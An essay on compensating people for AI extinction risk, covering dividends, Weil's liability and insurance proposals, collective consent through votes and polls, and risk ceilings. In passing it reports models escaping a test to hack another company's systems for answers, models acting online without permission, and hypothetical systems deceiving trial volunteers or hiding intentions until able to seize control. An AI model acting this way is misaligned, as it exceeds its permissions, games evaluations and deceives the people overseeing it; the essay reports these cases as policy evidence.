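Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear the risk of superintelligence along with everyone else, so fairness requires that she also get a reasonable share of the benefits if it goes well. They propose a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm itself. They add that charging innovators for the dangers they create, without rewarding them for the wider benefits, could discourage useful experiments.

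One way to share the benefits is a universal dividend. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. At 10% growth a year, the economy would take more than 40 years to reach that size, and many of the people who bore the risk would have died of other causes by then. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a prediction that output will double every year or even every month, which would make the wait much shorter.

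Suppose the dividend did begin soon after a successful launch. Under the utility function 5 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of its present level, the dividend would compensate someone who now lives on $1,000 a year for a risk of up to 19.6%, and an American who consumes $56,000 a year for a risk of up to 9.4%, slightly less than Hubinger's figure. But if AI took the American's job and the dividend became their only income, they would be poorer than before, because the dividend would not fully replace their lost wages, and it would not compensate them for any of the risk.

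Basing payments on the value of a statistical life would favour the rich, as the EPA's carbon figures did, whereas equal payments would favour the poor. A developer who paid each person only the least they would accept might therefore owe an American $100,000 and a farmer in Malawi a small fraction of that for the same danger. An equal dividend would avoid this disparity, but to leave nobody worse off it would have to match the largest sum anyone asked for.

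Developers could also give everyone shares in their companies before the launch. People who wanted money immediately could sell them, and those who kept them would have some protection if AI took their jobs. However, if everybody tried to sell, the only buyers would be other people who faced the same risk and had the same limited output to divide. Shares kept until after the launch would help people only if they survived it.

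Future payments also depend on the payer keeping a promise. Bostrom and colleagues think whoever controls the first superintelligence might gain enough power to determine the whole future. A girl in Azerbaijan would have little chance of suing an organisation that powerful for her dividend. Paying her in advance would remove the need to trust it, but the payment would have to come from present output.

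### People who refuse at any price

A practical difficulty is that someone else would have to manage children's payments. A newborn's parents might spend the dividend on themselves, or accept a risk for the child that is reasonable only for people their own age. *Pandemic risk*, an article on the expected losses from pandemics, notes that younger people tend to put a higher value on avoiding death, so an equal dividend could satisfy the parents without being enough for the child.

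Some adults would refuse any sum. Guria and colleagues suggest that some people who say "there is no amount of money" they would accept for a higher risk on the roads are expressing disapproval. Most people take small risks for their own purposes, such as driving when a bus would be less convenient, but they can consistently refuse to let a company buy the right to endanger them. And if utility has an upper limit, even someone willing to bargain would have to refuse any sum once the risk was high enough.

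A developer could send these people the dividend anyway, but they would still consider themselves worse off, so the launch would not be a Pareto improvement. Receiving the money would not mean they had consented either, as in Dworkin's example of the painting.

Wages for dangerous work don't have this problem, because a person who thinks the pay is too low can turn down the job. Estimates based on those wages therefore come from people who accepted the risk, and may understate what everyone else would demand. The extra pay that was enough for a miner might not be enough for a neighbour who refused to work underground, and who couldn't refuse a risk of extinction.

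## Making developers pay through liability and insurance

Paying everyone in advance would cost more than any developer has. Under liability, a firm pays only after an accident, but the prospect of paying may still make it careful beforehand.

Suppose a leak at a factory would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours' homes, and a $50,000 valve would cut the chance of a leak by one percentage point. If the neighbours can't sue, the valve only costs the owner money. If they can sue, the valve saves the owner $100,000 on average, so it is worth buying. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and liability turns it into one of the firm's own costs.

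In most accident cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this would be very hard to prove against an AI developer. Nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a victim may be unable to name the precaution the developer missed. Courts also seldom ask whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a court asks whether the driver of an SUV was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He would instead apply strict liability, under which someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the resulting harm however careful they were.

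### Harm beyond what a firm can pay

Even strict liability fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to bring or hear a case. It also fails for much smaller catastrophes, because the damages would far exceed insurance coverage. Gabriel Weil said on Daniel Filan's podcast (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024) that insurance policies tended to stop at about $10 billion. At $10 million per statistical life, that would cover 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would cost $10 trillion.

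Once the damages exceed a firm's assets and insurance, the firm pays nothing more for making the catastrophe worse. If a firm could pay at most $100 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of doing that much harm would cost it $100,000 on average, and so would the same chance of doing $100 trillion of harm. The firm has no financial reason to treat the second risk differently, even though the expected harm is 1,000 times greater.

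### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, the developer would pay for both the harm it did and the larger risk it ran. The payment for the larger risk would be punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation for the victim's actual losses.

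Suppose each use of a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a harm valued at $100 trillion. The expected harm is

$100 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $100 million per use

Suppose also that such systems cause an accident that a court can deal with once in every 1,000 uses. The developer pays only on those occasions, so to face the full expected cost it must pay

$100 million × 1,000 = $100 billion per accident

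in addition to compensating the victims.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages S that a plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from outcomes too large for anyone to compensate, $100 million here. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. E_P measures how much the precautions that prevent this kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that measure over all compensable harms. If the accident does $10 million of damage once in 1,000 uses, C_T is $10,000. If E_P equals E_A, the victims together receive $100 million × 1,000, or $100 billion.

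However, Weil also suggests that courts could estimate C_T mainly by adding up the harm a system has actually done. That would make C_T $10 million, so the punitive damages would be only $100 million. A developer that paid this once in 1,000 uses would expect to pay $100,000 per use, a thousandth of the harm it risked.

His main example, which *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) works out in dollars, has the same problem. An AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. The developer pays for the whole risk only if an accident like this was certain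 to happen. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, the punitive damages should total $20 billion.

Weil adds compulsory insurance for developers that can't afford such damages or don't believe they will owe them. A developer as confident as LeCun might ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but it would still have to persuade an insurer to cover it before launching a system. The insurer would have a reason to examine the system carefully because its own money would be at risk.

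### Deterrence without compensation

These payments would do almost nothing for most of the people at risk. Each participant in the clinical trial would receive $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury, while everyone else the system endangered would receive nothing. Even if a court divided the $100 billion from the first example among everyone alive, each person would get $12.50, and only if an accident happened before any catastrophe did.

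The damages are meant to change what developers do. A developer that expected to pay $100 million per use might spend $40 million per use to halve the risk, because that would save it $50 million in expected damages. A developer that expected to pay $100,000 would not. Weil also thinks developers might wait six months for better safety tools if they feared having to pay the damages.

A developer could still decide to take the risk. If it went ahead while expecting to pay the full cost, its gains would exceed the harm it expected to cause, as valued by the court. Weil's scheme therefore makes developers pass a version of the Kaldor-Hicks test before they launch, but it doesn't make them compensate the losers or ask for anyone's consent.

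### If no warning comes

Damages for near misses would do little to deter developers who expected no near misses. A system that planned to seize control might behave well until it could succeed, in which case no near miss would come before the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare.

Recent incidents suggest that at least some systems do show warning signs. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. But these incidents did little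 damage, so there may be little to sue over. They also don't show that a more capable system would show warning signs so early.

The number of warning accidents also limits how large a catastrophe the damages can cover. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, the damages for each accident have to cover a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. The table shows the largest harm that developers would fully pay for. Its first amount is Weil's estimate of the largest insurance policies available, and the second is the limit he assumed in his original paper.

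| Warning accidents per catastrophe | If a developer can pay $10 billion | If a developer can pay $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. Even a developer that could pay $1 trillion per accident would face the full cost only if it expected 80,000 warning accidents for every extinction. The $100 trillion in the earlier example is equivalent to only ten million deaths.

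The scheme therefore suits small risks better than the ones that most worry Hubinger. If each system had a 10% chance of killing everyone and caused one lawsuit first, there would be only about ten warnings per extinction. Damages large enough to bankrupt the developer are a powerful threat, but a system with a 1% risk would bankrupt it too, so the developer would have no financial reason to reduce the risk from 10% to 1%.

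Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula partly deals with this, because if accidents became half as frequent, the damages for each would double to $200 billion and the expected bill would stay the same. But a developer that could pay only $100 billion would halve its expected bill by preventing half the small accidents, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely.

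### Odds that a jury would have to estimate

A court would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was that didn't happen. In the first example, a jury that put the chance at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would raise the damages from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten.

Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Experts could test whether a system was capable of causing a particular catastrophe and, if so, how likely it was to cause it. The jury would then estimate what a reasonable developer should have believed before the launch. Weil adds that any safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. This is a fair reply to people who would prefer detailed regulation.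 But juries' errors would average out only over many cases, and a single award of $100 billion could bankrupt a company.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that such damages would send developers a noisy and indirect signal. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. For extinction, that charge would work as a tax, since the government would never have to pay a claim. Its advantage is that it would apply even if no warning accident occurred. Weil thinks officials know too little about a system's risk at launch to set the right charge.

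American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges rarely allow them to be many times the victim's losses, partly because the Constitution guarantees due process. In the first example, they would be 10,000 times the losses. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow this. A statute could also warn developers, which might ease the constitutional problem.

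### The nuclear precedent

The United States has already dealt with nuclear power, an industry whose worst accidents nobody would fully insure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what plant owners must pay after an accident and requires them to have cover up to that limit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, the limit helped attract private investment.

The cover has two layers. Each reactor site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, which brings the total cover to about $15.5 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would raise it to nearly $16.3 billion.

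*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, and nobody else would be liable. Developers would have to carry insurance up to a limit well above what they could pay from their own funds. The limit would keep the risk insurable and premiums affordable.

Weil thought in 2024 that limiting liability in this way made sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. With a limit of $15.5 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion harm would have an expected cost to the whole industry of $15,500, instead of $100 million. He also argued that regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe. But a limit barely weakens deterrence if developers couldn't have paid more anyway. It conflicts more directly with near-miss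 damages, which might have to be much higher than the limit.

Weil later saw a use for the second layer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests making every leading developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version in which riskier firms would pay larger shares, based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue. Sharing the cost would increase the money available after a disaster that people survived.

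Weil also concedes that compulsory insurance would mainly price the harms that insurers could afford to cover. An insurer has little reason to charge for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, and none to charge for extinction. Requiring full cover for the worst case would amount to a ban, because no insurer could provide it. Weil would instead require only the cover that insurers can provide, which would leave the risk of extinction out of the premium. He relies on other measures for the uninsured risks, though he expects that better containment and monitoring would reduce both these and the insured risks.

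Investors could provide some extra cover by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value after a specified disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that five large developers could support $350 million to $500 million of these bonds at first. The bonds' price would not reflect the risk of extinction, because extinction would kill investors whether or not they owned any.

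### Law and insurance in 2026

No major jurisdiction has adopted anything close to Weil's full proposal. In the United States, most claims against developers still depend on negligence or on rules about defective products. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. Without requiring proof of carelessness, the bill would make a developer liable when its system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen the conduct.

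Other American proposals focus on audits. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which certification by such auditors would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill to protect certified developers from some lawsuits failed.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised rules on defective products cover software, but CSIS expects them to produce few successful claims. In Britain, people harmed by AI usually have to prove negligence.

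Insurers are becoming more cautious. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that existing policies probably covered most small AI accidents, but not catastrophes. By April 2026, according to CSIS, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One insurer's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

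Some specialist insurers now sell AI policies, usually covering no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect the market to grow as the cyber insurance market did. It would have to be much larger to cover Weil's damages. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, enough to pay 0.3% of the $100 billion in the first example.

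## Collective consent through votes and public decisions

Liability and insurance still leave the developer to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Under collective consent, the public would decide instead, through a vote or some other public procedure. No single person could veto the risk, but the decision would also expose people who voted against the risk to it.

### Häggström's two proposals

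In August 2025, Häggström called for "democratically legitimate collective consent" in place of individual consent. This would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who knew a lot about it, and he wrote that "we have none of this" at present. He thinks companies would need such consent even if their plans succeeded, because success would still upend the labour market and transform society.

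In 2026, Häggström argued that anyone who wants to build superintelligence should first obtain the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population." He said that requiring everyone's consent might be "a bit much" even for him.

National elections might satisfy the first proposal, so American voters could perhaps authorise American companies. A US election couldn't satisfy the second, because only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Elections also settle many issues at once, so someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy has said little about AI. A world majority would answer a single question, but Häggström doesn't explain who would ask it or how large a "solid" majority must be.

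### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made a similar demand in an open letter that Fortune (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can do so "safely and controllably". The ban would also stay in place until the project had "strong public buy-in".

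*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. More than 71,000 people have signed.

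The statement leaves almost every important term undefined, though a single sentence can't settle much and vaguer wording is easier for such different people to sign. "Safely" could mean a one in a million chance of extinction or a 1% chance. A consensus might or might not count as "broad" if a tenth of researchers dissented. The statement also doesn't specify whose public must agree, what share would count as "strong", or whether agreement requires a vote.

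The statement also gives the public less power than Häggström does. If scientists must first agree that superintelligence will be safe, little risk will be left for anyone to accept. The public could refuse a system that scientists considered safe, perhaps to protect jobs, but it couldn't knowingly accept a 5% risk in return for a cure for cancer. Russell, who also signed, described the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers only the first condition.

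### What surveys have found

Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did", though the poll covered only one country.

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed people online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the national population. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, but the description gave no probability of disaster. The table shows how respondents wanted such AI to be developed and how each group would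 probably vote in two imaginary referendums.

| View of superhuman AI | Share | Vote on continuing as now | Vote on a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | against | for |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% | against | against |
| Ambiguous | 16% | unclear | unclear |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% | for | against |

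A proposal to continue as now would lose even if everyone in the ambiguous group, and the few people missing from the table, voted for it. A permanent ban would probably lose too, so whoever chose the question could largely determine the result.

Campaigners have sometimes overstated these findings. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes the about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business.

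Respondents could also support several policies at once. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, but a government that had to choose between the two would learn little from their answers.

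Polls in 2026 found similar unease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Another September poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

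People who say AI is developing too fast may not be thinking of extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. None of these questions measured what chance of extinction people would accept in return for longer lives or greater wealth, which a developer would need to know.

The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the risk. Before the event, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was about 50%, ten times the median for a similar question in the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and a public hearing open to anyone might attract a similar crowd.

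### Why a poll is not consent

Even a perfect poll would not authorise anyone to impose a risk of extinction. Respondents only give an opinion, and most know that nothing will happen as a result. They have no power to refuse the risk, and nobody has appointed them to decide for others. Voters in a binding referendum have more reason to learn about the question, and those who lose have at least had a chance to vote and campaign.

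Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. If a developer claims that the public has silently accepted the risk, a survey in which only 16% of respondents would leave superhuman AI to business or speed it up is strong evidence against that claim. A survey showing 80% support would not be equally strong evidence of consent, because people can support a project in general and still expect to be asked before it starts.

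### Sweden's nuclear waste veto

Sweden has a working system of group consent for a dangerous project. Its municipalities can veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on their land, as Bråkenhielm (2014) describes in *Transparency, Consent, and Democracy*. The government can override the veto in certain cases of national interest, but SKB, the company responsible for the waste, promised not to build in Östhammar if the municipality refused.

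SKB began looking for volunteers in 1992. Twelve municipalities responded positively, and SKB selected eight. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, held referendums in 1995 and 1997 and voted against even a preliminary study, so SKB stopped pursuing sites there. It chose Östhammar in 2009 and applied for permission to build in 2011. Östhammar's council voted in favour in October 2020, and the Swedish government approved the repository in January 2022.

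The process took almost 30 years and gave communities several chances to say no. It also shows how hard informed consent is for a group. SKB's application ran to about 10,000 pages, including a 497-page technical safety case. Bråkenhielm asks how far local politicians, let alone the public, could give informed consent to it. SKB's application had a 40-page summary, but readers had to trust the people who wrote it.

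He also discusses an American commission that wanted a similar system. Its members asked who belongs to the "host community", since a neighbouring town may be nearly as exposed but have no veto. They worried that local officials might not represent everyone, and that poor communities might volunteer out of desperation. Some of these problems would be smaller for AI, because everyone on Earth is in the host community.

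The main difference is that Sweden needed only one site. Malå could refuse without stopping the project, and people who wanted the repository could still have it elsewhere. If France refused superintelligence and the United States went ahead, French people would be just as exposed to the risk. France's refusal would protect them only if it also stopped the Americans, so an effective national veto over AI would have to bind every other country.

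SKB's promise is easier to copy. An AI company could announce that it would not launch superintelligence without a favourable vote, even if the law allowed it to. But a promise by one company would do little unless its rivals made it too.

### Why a majority might bind a minority

Some decisions, such as whether a town has the storage tank or the world has superintelligence, can have only one outcome for the whole group. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that a political body has to move one way, and so should follow its majority. If one person's refusal could settle the matter, that person would count for more than everyone else together. Majority rule gives every voter the same weight and treats both options equally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that does this and also ensures that a vote changed in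 an option's favour breaks a tie for that option and never makes it lose.

That is a good reason to let the majority choose a site for a school, but less clearly a reason for the losers to accept a risk of death. People usually accept losing a vote because they can try again later and because constitutions protect some things from the majority. A council can't vote to kill a resident to balance its budget, for example. Extinction would remove any chance of winning a later vote, and it would take the minority's lives, which constitutions are supposed to protect.

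Conscription is probably the closest precedent. Elected parliaments have sent young men to war, including men who opposed the war or were too young to vote. Defenders of conscription say the whole country would otherwise face a worse danger, and many countries exempt conscientious objectors. Supporters of AI would have to show that going without it was comparably dangerous, and they could not exempt anyone from the risk.

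Another argument for letting a majority decide is that people who vote for superintelligence would share the risk, unlike a majority that votes to put a toxic dump in somebody else's district. Sharing the risk should make voters more careful, but it doesn't protect people with more to lose than the typical voter.

Suppose again that a launch carries a 25% risk of human extinction and would otherwise add 20 years to every life. On Bostrom's simplest formula, everyone with less than 60 years left should vote yes, which includes most of the world's adults but not healthy newborns. About 30% of people alive are under 18, so an electorate of self-interested adults could approve the launch by a large majority even if it was a bad gamble for most children. In practice, parents would also consider their children's interests, but the children would have no vote and would depend on adults to protect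 them.

Some also argue that majorities tend to be right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to answer a factual question correctly, and they judge independently, a large majority is very likely to be correct. If 10,000 people each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance, but this falls to about 2% if each person has a 49% chance. Voters on AI would mostly rely on the same few experts and news reports, so their judgements would be far from independent. The theorem also doesn't apply to whether a known risk is worth taking, because that isn't a factual question.

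The case for majority rule is therefore strongest when a group must decide together and has no fairer way to do so. A vote then gives the losers a reason to accept the decision as legitimate. It doesn't follow that the majority may accept any level of risk on the losers' behalf.

### Procedure, threshold and information

A vote needs a threshold for approval, and a clear majority of voters can still be a minority of adults. If 60% of voters said yes in a worldwide vote with 60% turnout, only 36% of adults would have agreed, or about a quarter of everyone alive. Even if 60% of all people agreed, more than three billion would not have.

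A higher threshold, such as two-thirds, would favour whichever course continues if the vote fails. A pause is easier to reverse than a launch, which is a reason to require more than half of the vote for a launch. But no argument seems to show that the threshold should be two-thirds rather than three-fifths. Such figures in constitutions are partly a matter of convention, and the figure in a rule for AI would have to be too.

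A worldwide vote that counted people would let the seven most populous countries, which contain slightly over half the world's population, outvote everyone else. Counting countries instead would let the smaller half of the United Nations' 193 members decide, though they contain less than 5% of the world's population. Requiring a majority of both people and countries would reduce each danger but make approval harder. An honest worldwide vote would be difficult under any rule because many people live under governments that don't hold free elections.

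The level of information voters need is harder to specify. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do. Among those with high scores, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This suggests that a better-informed public might be less willing to take the risk. However, 46% of people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development. Organisers could therefore favour the result they wanted by choosing how to define "informed".

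A citizens' assembly could help voters judge the risk. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen people to hear evidence on abortion before its 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could question experts who disagree, as LeCun and Hubinger do, and publish an account that most voters would have time to read. Its members could not consent for everyone else, but their advice might be more trustworthy than a developer's.

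Many people may not want a public vote. In the Bryson Gillette poll, respondents most favoured leaving decisions about whether and how to develop superhuman AI to international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies themselves. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* found that more than half of 400 American voters wanted international treaties and organisations to manage AI risks, while about 26% chose technology companies. If the public knowingly delegated the decision to such a body, that would also be a form of collective consent, provided that the public could take the power back.

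### Withdrawing consent

A group can withdraw consent more easily than an individual, because a majority that changes its mind can order everyone to stop, as long as stopping is still possible. The American commission that Bråkenhielm discusses recommended deciding in stages, with a chance to revisit each decision. Voters could likewise approve AI research first and decide later whether to train a more capable system.

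Elections are probably too slow a way to obtain collective consent to the risks of AI development. Companies release new models every few months, while most governments serve for four or five years. A standing body with the power to stop development could act between votes, although voters would then rely on its judgement instead of their own.

Repeated votes also favour supporters of a launch, who need to win only once. If each referendum had an independent 20% chance of approving a launch, the chance of at least one approval in ten votes would be 89%. Requiring two approvals several years apart would make an accidental yes less likely, but people who are already ill would have to wait longer.

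### Whether elected governments already give consent

Developers might reply that democratic governments already know about the risk and allow them to continue. Citizens elect representatives so that they don't have to vote on everything. A government can build a dam or sign a treaty without a referendum, and people who dislike the decision can vote the government out.

This argument has some force in countries where voters can choose between policies on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that AI data centres became prominent in major American races before the midterm elections of November 2026. But few Americans thought either main party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. A representative may sometimes overrule public opinion, but this is very different from the election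 Häggström had in mind. Letting companies keep developing AI also differs from voting to accept a stated risk.

Moreover, an American government can speak only for Americans. In a July 2026 speech, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that an experiment was under way on human societies "without a plan and without consent", and that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. His answer was to give every country a seat in the UN's discussions.

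Guterres went further in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked UN members to start discussing a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year. He addressed the call to governments and did not propose a public vote or ask that development depend on anyone's consent.

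A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about the risks, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham said "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. He wants the public to know about the risks, which consent would require, but he did not propose asking whether people accept them.

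Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to endorsing a right of refusal when she spoke at the same summit as Guterres. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of buying them. Such a switch could protect a bank in Barbados from an AI system that the country had bought, but it would not protect Barbadians from a superintelligent system running somewhere else.

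## Risk ceilings and fair sharing of risk and benefit

A veto, a referendum or a kill switch protects people by letting them refuse a risk. Other standards limit the risks anyone may impose, without requiring consent. The simplest is a risk ceiling, which prohibits any activity whose probability of causing a catastrophe exceeds a set maximum. Others would require a fair exchange of risks and benefits, or require developers to prove that the risk is low and that no safer alternative exists.

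### Trinity and Compton's limit

Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, may have had a risk ceiling in mind before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. He reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck published this figure in 1959 after interviewing him. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

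It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability. The 1946 report by Emil Konopinski and two colleagues compared the energy that nuclear reactions in heated air would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. This comparison gives a safety margin rather than a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition was impossible.

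The remaining danger was that the physicists had made a mistake. Häggström quotes their worry about "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of good experimental evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010 that any estimate of a tiny risk should include the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the risk is really one in 100. The total is then about

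1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

which is more than three times Compton's limit. Such errors do happen. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about six megatons of TNT, but it reached 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

Häggström finds a similar caution in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company thought the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources. It called for further research but released the model anyway. The physicists had an equation for the process they feared, but nobody has one for an AI system taking control.

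### The Faust parameter

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson's own figure is 2%, nearly 7,000 times Compton's. Aaronson argues that a 2% risk is worth taking for the hope that AI will save people from the many other threats to humanity.

Suppose that other dangers have a 3% chance of causing extinction this century, and that AI would halve this to 1.5% while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would be

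1 − (0.98 × 0.985) ≈ 3.5%

so AI would make extinction more likely overall. To break even, it could add no more than about 1.5%. A reader of *On extinction risk over time and AI* considers literal extinction from anything other than advanced AI to be "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future. If that is right, there is almost no other extinction risk for AI to remove, and the case for accepting 2% depends on benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth.

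Aaronson's figure covers continued AI development as a whole, not each new release. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

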